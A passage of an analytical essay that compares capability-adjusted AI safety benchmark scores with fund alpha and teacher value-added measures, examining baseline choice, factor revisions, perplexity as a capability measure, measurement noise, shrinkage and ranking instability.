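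Changing the index can also reverse a ranking. Suppose government bills return 3% and two indices, P and Q, both return 9%. Two funds each return 10% but move differently with each index.

| Fund | Return | Beta against P | Alpha against P | Beta against Q | Alpha against Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10% | 1.3 | −0.8% | 0.9 | +1.6% |
| South | 10% | 1.0 | +1.0% | 1.2 | −0.2% |

South's manager ranks above North's when measured against index P, but below when measured against index Q. Roll (1978), in *Ambiguity when Performance is Measured by the Securities Market Line*, imagines a contest in which people choose portfolios from a fixed list of assets and judges declare the consistent winners to be superior managers. If the judges score by alpha, a fund like South could win consistently while they use P and lose once they switch to Q.

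Economists have tried to work around this problem. In *Market Proxies, Correlation, and Relative Mean-Variance Efficiency*, Prono develops a test of the CAPM that starts from a stated belief about how closely the proxy follows the true market, and finds that ignoring the proxy's error biases tests towards rejecting the theory. A simpler reply is that an investor doesn't need the true market portfolio to know whether a fund did better than an index fund available at the time. That seems right, but the answer then applies only to that index fund. The reply also doesn't work for AI, because nobody can buy a unit of general capability and compare its safety with a given model's.

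### Alpha without a manager

A benchmark can be checked directly by applying it to simulated funds that nobody manages. Kothari and Warner (1998), in *Evaluating Mutual Fund Performance*, simulated 336 of them, starting one each month from January 1964 to December 1991. Each fund bought equal amounts of 50 randomly chosen shares from the New York and American stock exchanges and replaced all of them at the start of its second and third years. Because the shares were chosen at random, the alphas should have averaged zero. Against the standard value-weighted index, the average Jensen alpha was 0.27% a month, or 3.24% a year. With Fama and French's three factors, the average alpha was −0.10% a month, or about −1.2% a year.

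Both averages were statistically significant. The extra factors made the error smaller but also changed its sign, so a random fund looked skilled under one model and incompetent under the other. The two averages differed by about 4.4 percentage points a year, four times the 1.1% by which Jensen's real funds fell short. The Jensen alpha was probably large partly because equal holdings put much more money into small companies than a value-weighted index does, and small companies' shares had returned more than the CAPM predicts.

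Cremers, Petajisto and Zitzewitz (2013) found in *Should Benchmark Indices Have Alpha?* that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had an alpha of 0.82% a year against Carhart's four-factor model. A fund that copied the index and charged 0.1% a year would therefore appear to add about 0.7% a year. Part of the cause was that the market factor included securities other than ordinary shares, such as closed-end funds (listed companies that hold other investments). They fixed the problem by making small changes to the factors, or by building factors from indices that investors can buy. The models built from indices performed best.

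### Benchmarks that change after the fact

Most researchers download the Fama-French factors from Kenneth French's website, which revises the whole history from time to time. *Noisy Factors* (Akey, Robertson and Simutin, 2024, in press at the *Review of Finance*) compared archived versions from 2005 to 2022. Between the 2005 and 2006 versions, only 2% of the monthly returns on the value factor (HML) stayed the same, and the average absolute change was 0.18 percentage points a month.

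They then estimated annual alphas for American share funds from 1980 to 2021, changing nothing but the version of the factors:

| Effect of switching from the 2010 to the 2022 version | French's factors | Factors built with fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Alphas that changed by more than one percentage point | More than half | 0.24% |
| Significant alphas that lost their significance | 37% | Fewer than 3% |

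For the right-hand column, Akey and colleagues used one program to construct the factors from the raw data available at each date, so any change in that column comes from corrections to the data. The changes in French's factors must therefore come mostly from revisions to the method, such as a decision in or after 2015 to apply accounting rules from the early 1990s to past years. The largest funds were no less affected than the smallest. Using longer periods helped somewhat. With five years of returns, 19% of significant alphas from the 2000s lost their significance, compared with 33% with one year.

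These figures support Roll's warning about high correlations. The monthly differences between the 2010 and 2022 versions of the value factor had a standard deviation of 0.60 percentage points, compared with about 3.6 for the factor itself, so the two versions must have had a correlation of almost 0.99. Yet switching between them, along with the matching versions of the market and size factors, changed most alphas noticeably.

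Akey and colleagues found no consistent evidence that newer versions of the model explain returns any better, which makes the revisions harder to accept. The revisions did improve the apparent performance of the value factor. The public learned only in 2023 that staff at Dimensional Fund Advisors, which sells value funds, have produced the factors since 2003 under Fama and French's supervision. Akey and colleagues don't accuse anyone of manipulation. In their law article, Robertson and colleagues give examples in which the revisions alone could decide an expert's conclusion.

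Advisor Perspectives' *Investors Can't Always Trust Data* (2024), by a former Dimensional employee, defends the revisions as normal because building any dataset takes many judgments and new information arrives. It also advises readers never to treat an estimate of a financial variable as a fact. This is a reasonable defence of the people who maintain the factors, but it doesn't solve the problem for a manager whose alpha changes sign depending on the year the file was downloaded.

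### Image classifiers and their control test

The closest parallel in machine learning is effective robustness, the difference between a classifier's actual accuracy on differently collected photographs (shifted data) and the accuracy predicted from its score on the ordinary test. Taori and colleagues motivate it with two image classifiers. The first gets 80% of the ordinary photographs right and 75% of the shifted ones, and the second gets 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted photographs, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two sets, while the first's drops only five.

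Accuracies near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so Taori and colleagues fit their line to logits, where logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x)). For a model with accuracy x on the ordinary test, the predicted accuracy on the shifted data is

β(x) = expit(w × logit(x) + b)

where expit converts a logit back into an accuracy, and w and b are the slope and intercept. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected to imitate the original ImageNet test, this line explains almost all of the variation among standard models.

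The formula needs an ordinary test, and ImageNet was the obvious choice while everyone trained on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted data. The YFCC models looked more robust when the researchers controlled for ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when they controlled for accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC.

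A model does relatively badly on a control test that doesn't match its training data. The low control score lowers the model's predicted score, which makes the prediction easier to beat. Each group therefore looks good when the control comes from the other group's data.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to control for both tests at once, so that the baseline is a plane rather than a line:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b)

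Here x is accuracy on ImageNet and y is accuracy on a test set from the other training collection. They fitted the plane to more than 100 models for each comparison, including many trained on mixtures of the two collections. The table below shows effective robustness in percentage points, averaged over four sets of shifted images. LAION is another collection of captioned images.

| Models | Controlling for ImageNet only | Controlling for both tests |
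|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| Trained on ImageNet, in the YFCC comparison | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| Trained on LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| Trained on ImageNet, in the LAION comparison | −5.05 | −0.02 |

Most of the differences disappear, and the fit improves, in one case sharply. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of objects, while the two tests together explained 98%.

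Adding a second control can never worsen the fit to the models used for fitting, so a check on models that Shi and colleagues left out of the fitting is more convincing. For this they used CLIP-style models that another group had trained on LAION. These models appeared to have 22.6 points of effective robustness on average with the ImageNet control alone, and 1.3 with both controls. Some models kept more of their advantage. Those that combined a LAION model with a version of itself retrained on ImageNet fell from 8.3 points to 4.7, though Shi and colleagues weren't sure which training data should count for such hybrids.

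This changes how one should read the earlier CLIP results. Researchers had concluded that CLIP's large and varied training data made it robust, but Shi and colleagues think much of the apparent robustness came from using a control test that suited the other models. CLIP-style models can still be more accurate on sketches and artistic renderings, but controlling for both tests removes much of what an analyst would call robustness. Someone who regards collecting varied data as the achievement might object that the second control removes exactly what deserves credit, and a regression can't settle that disagreement.

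The remedy also requires knowing what every model was trained on. Shi and colleagues note that it can't be applied directly to large models with private training data, which would include most commercial language models.

### The five models with a second capability measure

Suppose the capability scores of the five imaginary models came from a knowledge test, and the analyst replaces it with a test of how well each model works as an agent. The safety scores stay the same. This change is plausible because Wang and colleagues warn that their knowledge composite leaves out tool use and planning.

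| Model | Safety | Knowledge | Residual | Agent skill | Predicted safety | New residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | 40 | −3 | 40 | 58.2 | −5.2 |
| B | 69 | 50 | +7 | 80 | 77.8 | −8.8 |
| C | 64 | 60 | −4 | 50 | 63.1 | +0.9 |
| D | 73 | 70 | −1 | 60 | 68.0 | +5.0 |
| E | 81 | 80 | +1 | 70 | 72.9 | +8.1 |

The new line is 38.6 + 0.49 × agent skill. B falls from first place to last, although its behaviour hasn't changed. It looked unusually safe for a model with a modest knowledge score, but it has the highest agent score of the five, and its safety score is well below what the new line predicts for that level of skill.

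A much smaller disagreement between the two measures can have a similar effect on the ranking. Their correlation is only 0.4, which may be lower than the correlation between real measures, since the twelve capability benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. If the second measure only swapped B and C, giving them 60 and 50, its correlation with the knowledge test would be 0.9. The residuals for A to E would then be −2, +1, +2.5, −1.5 and 0, and C would rise from last place to first.

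The damage depends on how closely the safety test follows capability. Suppose a safety score has the same correlation k with two capability measures, and the measures have a correlation r with each other. The correlation between the two sets of residuals is then

1 − k²(1 − r) ÷ (1 − k²)

| Correlation of safety with capability (k) | Agreement of residuals if r = 0.7 | Agreement of residuals if r = 0.9 |
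|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | −0.28 | 0.57 |

The choice of capability measure matters a great deal for ETHICS and TruthfulQA, which had correlations just above 0.8 with capability in Ren and colleagues' panel, but hardly matters for a test such as Discrim-Eval, which had a correlation of about 0.33. This is inconvenient for supporters of adjustment, because the tests that most need it are also the most sensitive to the baseline. When capability explains nearly all of a score, the residual is small, and a slight change in the prediction can easily outweigh it.

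### Capability indices that someone re-estimates

Today's capability indices, like the Fama-French factors, are estimates that may be revised. The capabilities score in *Safetywashing* is a principal component, so adding models or benchmarks changes the weights and therefore the scores of models already in the panel. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, also combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The index's best score has recently risen by about 16.6 points a year, so that interval covers roughly five months of progress.

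A revision to Epoch's capability scores affects a capability-adjusted safety score only if it changes the models' relative spacing. If Epoch added ten points to every model's score or doubled every gap, the regression's intercept or slope would change, but each residual would stay the same. A fund's alpha is more sensitive to revisions because it is an intercept. If a revision raises a factor's average return by 0.04 percentage points a month, a fund with a slope of 0.5 on that factor loses about 0.24 percentage points of alpha a year, even if the factor's ups and downs stay the same.

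No study seems to have done for capability indices what Akey and colleagues did for factors, so nobody knows how much old residuals would change. The Epoch index already has more than one version. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Anthropic calculates its own from a mixture of public and internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Outsiders also can't recompute a score that depends on private tests.

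### The dispute over perplexity

A simpler measure might avoid these problems. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and they can record how well it does on text it hasn't seen:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A token is a word or part of a word. If a model always gave the actual next token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4. Lower perplexity is better. Using it avoids the need to choose twelve benchmarks, but someone still has to choose the text on which to measure it.

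In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in November that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Each company could agree not to pass certain limits until it was better able to understand and monitor its models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss curve and several objections. Both write about the pace of AI development, not about adjusting safety scores, but they disagree about which number should represent general capability.

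Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news site's summary of Kaplan's article, lists these figures for OpenAI's models, with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index in the last column:

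| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose all four models had the same raw score on a safety test where more capable models usually do better. With loss as the baseline, GPT-4.5 would have the lowest adjusted score, because it has the best loss and therefore the highest predicted score. With the capability index, o3 would have the lowest. These models illustrate an objection and aren't a random sample, but they aren't obscure either. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost level, although they were released nearly three years apart. An analyst who used that graph as a baseline would expect about the same safety score from both.

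Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much of the differences in model scores perplexity fails to capture. The study predicted the Epoch index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each one's release date and its base model's perplexity. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best such models were improving overall. Two models with equal perplexity released 18 months apart would therefore differ by about ten points on the index.

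An analyst could add release date to the regression, as Ivanov did. For safety scores, this would bring back the problem of safety effort. Effort probably also rises with time, so the regression would remove some of its effect along with that of the extra capability.

Loss is also hard to compare across companies. According to oaoage, each company measures it with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the levels. Mowshowitz adds that models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data. Ivanov avoided part of this problem by measuring open models directly and correcting for differences in tokenization. The choice of test text (web pages, code or a miscellaneous set) then made little difference to the result, so not every choice in a baseline matters.

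One advantage of perplexity as a baseline is that developers measure it before most safety training, much as a school records last year's scores before this year's teacher begins. If later safety training makes a model less capable, its perplexity baseline stays the same, so the developer can't get a better adjusted score from the loss, as it could with a capability index measured on the finished model. The drawback is that the residual then includes everything else the later training adds, such as skill as an agent. Perplexity is therefore better for judging what a developer did with a given base model than for judging whether the finished model is safe for its level of capability.

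### Several baselines, frozen versions and peers

Supporters of adjustment can answer that analysts don't have to rely on a single baseline. In the five-model example, A is below the line and E is above it with either measure, so an analyst could report both results with some confidence. B, C and D change sign depending on the measure, and the analyst should report B as a range from −8.8 to +7.

Putting both measures into one regression, as Shi and colleagues did, works less well here. The residuals for A to E become +0.6, −0.1, −1.0, +0.2 and +0.4, which puts A first, although A was below the line when each measure was used separately. Together the two measures explain 99.6% of the variance in the safety scores, mainly because the regression fits three coefficients to only five models. Shi and colleagues had over 100 models, many of them trained for the purpose. A panel of 20 or 40 language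 models could probably support two controls, but not the long list that critics might ask for.

Freezing the baseline would deal with revisions. Akey and colleagues ask researchers to state which version of the factors they used, and they provide fixed code so that the method stays the same while the data improve. The publisher of a capability index could likewise fix its benchmarks and weights and use them to score each new model. The index would become less useful as models improved, because a test doesn't distinguish between strong models if they all score nearly 100%. The publisher would then have to issue a new version and, ideally, score the same models on both versions. A frozen baseline can also be consistently wrong, as the value-weighted index was for Kothari and Warner's random funds.

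An analyst can use actual peers as the baseline instead of a fitted line. *Passive versus Active Fund Performance* compares active funds with the whole range of index funds, some of which also have positive alphas by luck or because of flaws in the benchmark. The best active funds outperform by less on this comparison, and their advantage disappears once the study accounts for the remaining risk in their returns. For AI, an analyst could compare a model with others that score close to it on several capability measures. In Wang and colleagues' extended panel, for instance, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 had nearly the same knowledge composite but very different scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks. Those models might differ on another capability measure, but the difference would have to be very large to explain that gap. Smaller gaps would be easier to explain this way. The analyst would also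 still have to decide which models count as peers, and a developer would have as much room to choose peers that make its model look good as a fund manager has when choosing an index.

### Comparing the baselines on one panel

Researchers could measure how much the choice of baseline matters, mostly with existing data. They would take one panel of models and adjust the same safety scores separately for a knowledge composite, a test of agent skill, the Epoch index and, for open models, perplexity. They would then compute the correlations between the sets of residuals and count the models whose residuals change sign. If the correlations were above 0.9, the choice of baseline would matter little for that safety test. The formula above suggests that the correlations will be lower for tests that follow capability closely.

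Choosing between baselines that disagree is harder. Shi and colleagues' check on models left out of the fit is a good start, since a baseline that can't predict new models' scores isn't worth subtracting. But the check isn't enough, because a baseline could pass it by picking up safety effort. Taori and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem by fitting their line only to models that nobody had tried to make robust. Developers could supply a similar baseline by training assistants of several sizes with the usual methods but no safety training, and testing them internally. A residual of zero would then mean that a model is as safe as an equally capable one with no safety training, whereas on today's panels it means only that the model is about average for its capability.

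## Whether individual scores are stable enough to rank

Even if everyone accepted the baseline, each residual would still contain noise. The gaps between neighbouring teachers, funds or models in a ranking are often smaller than the errors in their scores.

### Why adjustment adds noise

The safety score and the capability score both contain measurement error. If e is the error in the safety score and d the error in the capability score, then

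residual = (true safety − a − b × true capability) + e − b × d

Subtracting the prediction removes the real variation in safety that follows capability. It leaves all of e and adds d.

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that comes from real differences rather than error. If the safety score has reliability r, the capability score has reliability q, and their correlation is k, then

reliability of the residual = (r + k²q − 2k²) ÷ (1 − k²)

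The table assumes that both tests have a reliability of 0.9.

| Correlation of safety with capability (k) | Reliability of the residual |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 |

If the correlation were 0.9, the reliability would be about 0.05, because two tests with this much error can correlate that highly only if they measure the same thing. Adjustment therefore reduces reliability most for the tests that most need it.

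A stable score isn't necessarily a good one, though. *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues, 2009) notes that unadjusted class averages would probably be very stable, because teachers tend to get the same kinds of pupils every year. Adjusting for this removes the lasting advantage or disadvantage but makes the scores noisier.

### Shrinking a noisy score

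Shrinkage is the usual way to allow for noise. Koedel and colleagues give the formula as

shrunken score = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average

w = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

The weight w is the reliability of the estimate. Residuals average zero, so the second term is zero and the shrunken score is w times the residual.

Suppose the five imaginary models' true residuals have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise in one safety test has a standard deviation of 4 points. Reliability is then 9 ÷ (9 + 16) = 0.36, and Model B's residual of +7 shrinks to +2.5. If B averaged +7 over four independent tests, the error variance would fall from 16 to 4, reliability would rise to 9 ÷ (9 + 4) = 0.69, and the shrunken score would be +4.8.

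Shrinkage also gives a margin of error. If true residuals and test errors both follow bell curves, the estimate of B's true residual after one test is 2.5, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The chance that E, with a residual of +1, is actually safer for its capability than B is about 25%. If four tests gave the same average residuals, that chance would fall to about 4%.

Shrinkage pulls scores together, but it can change their order only if some are noisier than others. A model with a residual of +9 on a much noisier test (6 points of noise) would have a reliability of only 0.2 and a shrunken score of +1.8, which is below B's. In schools, shrinking noisier scores more keeps teachers with few pupils from filling both ends of the ranking, but it also gives an exceptional teacher with a small class a score close to average. Koedel and colleagues also cite studies in which shrinkage did little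 to make value-added estimates more accurate.

The analyst has to know how much of the variance is noise, which takes repeated measurements rather than one set of scores. The five residuals have an estimated variance of about 25. That fits a true standard deviation of 3 with a noise standard deviation of 4, but it fits a true standard deviation of zero with a noise standard deviation of 5 equally well, and in that case every score should shrink to zero.

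### The same teacher a year later

School systems have repeated measurements, because teachers get a new class each year. McCaffrey and colleagues studied mathematics teachers in five large Florida districts, leaving out teachers with fewer than 15 tested pupils in a year. They divided each year's estimate into three parts:

estimate = persistent effect + one-year change + sampling error

The persistent effect is the part of a teacher's score that stays the same from year to year. The one-year change could be a real change in the teaching or a shock to the whole class, and sampling error comes from variation among individual pupils. Stability is the persistent effect's share of the total variance, and it roughly equals the correlation between one year's scores and the next year's.

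These correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 for elementary teachers and from 0.3 to 0.7 for middle-school teachers, who teach more pupils. Sampling error made up 30% to 60% of the variance. The one-year changes were also large, and teachers' experience, degrees and recent training explained almost none of them.

McCaffrey and colleagues calculate where the teachers in one extreme fifth of the ranking would be a year later:

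| Position the next year | Stability of 0.3 | Stability of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Same fifth | 32% | 56% |
| Next fifth | 24% | 26% |
| Middle fifth | 19% | 12% |
| Fourth fifth away from the start | 15% | 5% |
| Opposite extreme | 10% | 1% |

The real rankings were similar to those in the 0.3 column. About a third of the teachers in the top fifth were there again the next year, and roughly one in ten had dropped to the bottom fifth.

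The choice of model also affects stability. Koedel and colleagues report correlations of 0.47 to 0.64 for ordinary value-added models and 0.18 to 0.33 for models that also control for the school. But a higher correlation can be a sign of bias. In Florida, the model that controlled for the previous year's score produced the most stable estimates, and McCaffrey and colleagues suspect this was partly because certain teachers always got the better pupils.

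Supporters of value-added scores reasonably reply that performance measures for salespeople, university faculty and baseball players have correlations like these from one period to the next, and employers still pay bonuses based on them. The year-to-year correlation also understates how closely one year's score tracks a teacher's persistent effect, because the next year's score is noisy too. In McCaffrey and colleagues' model, the correlation between one year's estimate and the persistent effect is the square root of the year-to-year correlation, so a year-to-year correlation of 0.36 implies a correlation of 0.6 with the persistent effect.

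Averaging over several years also makes scores more stable. With two years of data, stability rose to about 0.45 for elementary teachers and 0.56 for middle-school teachers, and with three years to about 0.55 and 0.66. Koedel and colleagues cite evidence that further years add little, partly because teachers' real performance changes over time.

McCaffrey and colleagues estimate how much noise would reduce the benefit of giving tenure only to the top 60% of a district's teachers. If the district knew exactly who those teachers were, average effectiveness would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations of pupils' scores. Using one year of estimates would reduce that gain by 47% for elementary teachers and 38% for middle-school teachers. Using two years would reduce it by about a third and a quarter, respectively. The policy would still do some good, but the gain is small even without noise, and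 the errors would mostly harm the teachers dismissed by mistake.

### Misclassified teachers

*Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models* (Schochet and Chiang, 2010) derives formulas for how often a school system mislabels upper-elementary teachers as low or high performers. A later article from the same work, *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, puts the likely error rate for comparing a teacher with the average at about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three years.

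The shrinkage example gives similar figures with a cruder method. If true residuals and noise both follow bell curves, a measure with a reliability of 0.36 puts about 30% of units on the wrong side of the average. A reliability of 0.69 still misplaces about 19%. Most of those units are close to the average, where the mistake matters least unless there is a cut-off there.

Rankings also change when the same pupils take a different test. Koedel and colleagues describe a 2007 study by J. R. Lockwood and others that split one mathematics test into questions on procedures and questions on problem solving, then estimated each teacher's value added on both. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only about 0.30. John Papay repeated the analysis in 2011 with more teachers and with estimates shrunk toward the mean, and found a correlation of 0.55. In Houston, teachers' value-added scores from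 two separate tests had a correlation of 0.59 in mathematics and 0.50 in reading.

Papay concluded that measurement error, rather than differences in content, explained most of the disagreement. If so, longer tests or more years of data would bring the rankings closer together. But if teachers are better at teaching one kind of mathematics than another, the rankings would still disagree with more data, and the district would have to decide which kind it cared about.

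### The statisticians' warning and the Houston ruling

The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) warns that the scores have large standard errors even with several years of data, which makes rankings unstable, and asks for a measure of precision with every estimate. At the time, states and districts were using the scores to set pay, award tenure, dismiss teachers and close schools. According to NCTQ, the statement attributes between 1% and 14% of the variation in pupils' academic growth to teachers. The American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2015) followed with its own advice on the scientific and technical limits of value-added models.

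The dispute reached federal court in Houston, where the school district had used value-added scores in decisions to dismiss teachers. The district bought the scores from SAS, a software company that sells a descendant of William Sanders's Tennessee system and treats its code as a trade secret. In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers could take their due process claim against the district to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. A teacher could lose a job because of an undetected error in the data or the code.

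The judge rejected the teachers' broader argument that the scores were too poor a measure for the district to use at all, so instability alone was not enough to win the case. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

An adjusted score is harder to verify than a raw one. A teacher can recount the marks on a test, but a value-added residual also depends on everyone else's results. Checking one score therefore requires all the data, and correcting one mistake can change other teachers' scores. AI safety residuals have the same problem.

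### Funds have long records and little signal

A fund reports returns every month, so one might expect its alpha to be much more precise than a teacher's score. It usually isn't, because the monthly noise is so large. Suppose a fund's return typically strays 5 percentage points a year from what its factor exposures predict. Over T years, the standard error of its alpha is about

5 ÷ √T

After ten years, the standard error of a manager's estimated alpha is 1.6 percentage points. A manager with a true alpha of 1% a year would need a century of returns before the estimate was two standard errors above zero.

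Mark Carhart's study of mutual funds, which found that momentum explained much of the winners' apparent skill, also found that rankings were very unstable. More than 80% of the funds in the top tenth had dropped out of it a year later, compared with the 90% expected by chance.

In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), Eugene Fama and Kenneth French tried to separate luck from skill by estimating how widely fund alphas would spread by luck alone. They took US stock funds from 1984 to 2006 and subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its returns, so that no fund in the adjusted data had any skill. They then redrew the months at random 10,000 times, using the same months for every fund to preserve the shocks that funds shared, and measured the spread of the resulting alphas.

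After costs, few real funds did well enough to suggest that their managers had enough skill to cover their fees. When Fama and French added the expenses back, the best funds did somewhat better than expected from luck alone, and the worst did somewhat worse. A spread in true alpha of about 1.25 percentage points a year fitted those results. With the noise assumed above, that spread gives one year's alpha a reliability of 0.06 and ten years' alpha a reliability of 0.38. A decade of returns would be about as informative as the single safety test in the shrinkage example.

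More recent data also show little persistence. S&P Dow Jones Indices reported in 2022 that, of more than 2,000 American share funds, none in the top quarter for the year to June 2018 stayed there in each of the next four years. By chance alone, about two would have. The funds were ranked by return, not alpha, so a change in which shares were popular could have pushed some skilled managers out of the top quarter.

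### Why skill might not persist in returns

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004) that alphas should not persist even if managers' skill does. Investors move money to managers who have done well. A larger fund is harder to run because its trades move prices and its best ideas can absorb only so much money. Investors keep adding money until they no longer expect to beat an index fund.

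In a simple version,

expected alpha = skill − size cost × fund size − fee

Suppose one manager could beat the benchmark by 4 percentage points on a very small fund and another could beat it by 2. Each billion dollars under management lowers returns by one percentage point, and both managers charge a 1% fee. Money flows into the first fund until it reaches $3 billion and into the second until it reaches $1 billion. Both funds then have an expected alpha of zero, although one manager is twice as good. The difference appears in the fees, which are $30 million a year for the first manager and $10 million for the second.

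*Hedge Fund Performance under Misspecified Models* (Ardia, Barras and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes skill, a manager's ability to extract value from the market, from alpha, which measures how much of that value reaches the investor.

Berk and Green's argument shows that managers can be skilled even if their alpha doesn't persist. But alpha wouldn't persist if managers were merely lucky either, so a lack of persistence isn't evidence of skill, and the argument doesn't justify ranking managers by alpha. It also doesn't carry over easily to the other two fields. A teacher might become less effective with a larger class, but principals don't enlarge classes until the teacher's value added falls to zero. A model's test results don't get worse because more people use it.

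### Errors that all the funds share

Noise in individual scores would matter less if it averaged out across a large group. Ardia and colleagues show that it often doesn't. Their data cover more than 20,000 hedge funds from 1994 to 2016. When a model omits a factor that many of these funds follow,

estimated alpha = true alpha + exposure to the omitted factor × that factor's own alpha

When a factor omitted from the model has high returns, the estimated alphas of all the funds exposed to it rise together, so even the average over thousands of funds is noisy.

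The rankings also change with the choice of model. Ardia and colleagues compared standard models with a new one that includes factors for common hedge fund strategies, such as following market trends. Only about 60% of the funds in the top tenth under the new model were also in the top tenth under the standard ones. An investor who can research only a handful of funds could easily end up with a different list depending on the model.

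### Small panels of AI models

Wang and colleagues ran into the problem of small panels when they audited agent-safety benchmarks. Among their first seven models, those best at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to do worst on AgentHarm, which tests compliance with harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64, which looks like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but it was +0.02 with 18 models.

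Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. In a quarter of the draws, the correlation was at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about as often as chance would produce if the two tests were unrelated. Even the result for all 18 models is fragile, since the correlation ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer is left out. Another early finding, a correlation of 0.85 between MMLU and the same R-Judge measure among nine models, fell to 0.16 among 20.

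Any adjustment would depend on the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks, which also weakened, from −0.44 to −0.16, as the panel grew from 21 models to 40. Before collecting the last batch, Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that the correlation would be between −0.20 and +0.25, but wrongly predicted that the interval around it would exclude −0.44. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so the true relationship may not have changed.

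A shift like this changes the adjusted scores of models that nobody has retested. In standardised ranks, the correlation is the slope of the line. If a model's capability is 1.5 standard deviations above average, the adjustment for its high capability would add 0.66 standard deviations to its safety score with a slope of −0.44, but only 0.24 with a slope of −0.16.

Another limit of the extended panel is that its 41 models come from only 12 developers. If developer identity accounts for roughly a third to a half of the variation after adjustment, as Wang and colleagues found, a rough calculation suggests that the panel is equivalent to about 20 independent models. Their strongest adjusted result, a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, has an interval from +0.17 to +0.97 when they resample developers instead of models.

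### Precise answers that disagree

By contrast, most individual benchmark scores in that audit are quite precise. Wang and colleagues randomly split each test's questions in half and checked whether the halves ranked the models alike. After correcting for the shorter length, they found a reliability of at least 0.96 for every test with many questions. When they resampled the questions, a model in the top quarter stayed there between 79% and 96% of the time, depending on the test. Teachers' rankings are much less stable from year to year, although a new class is a much harder check than a resampled set of questions.

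The blackmail-and-leak scenarios were an exception. Models that avoided blackmail did not always avoid leaks, and scores on the two halves of the test had a correlation of 0.54, which implies a reliability of 0.70 for the whole test. Each model ran only once on each benchmark, so the figures don't reflect variation between runs.

High reliability across questions shows that a test scores models consistently, but a different safety test may score them differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* covered 53 models from 31 families and found weak agreement between safety tests with the same label. Agreement was weak both among models released before October 2024 and among those released after, so the result probably isn't specific to one generation.

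How tests are scored seems to explain much of the agreement that does exist between them. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing an answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did. When the analysis distinguished tests only by whether a language model graded them, testing the same concept no longer predicted higher agreement. Similarly, a bias benchmark's results for gender tended to agree more with its own results for race than with another benchmark's results for gender.

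This resembles the disagreement between the two halves of the mathematics test in Lockwood's study, but Papay's explanation, measurement error, fits less well here. It can account for weak agreement between short, noisy tests, but not for the results in Wang and colleagues' study, where R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm ranked the same models differently despite reliabilities above 0.9. Those tests must be measuring different things, or measuring the same thing in ways that favour different models.

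### What repeated testing could fix

AI evaluators have an advantage that schools and investors lack, which is that they can repeat the measurement.

| | Teachers | Funds | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a repeat requires | Another year and another class | More months of returns | Another run, often within hours |
| What changes in the meantime | The pupils, and sometimes the teaching | The market, and often the fund's size | Little, if the developer keeps the version fixed |
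| What the units share | Schools, tests and curricula | Market shocks and omitted factors | Developers, training methods and graders |

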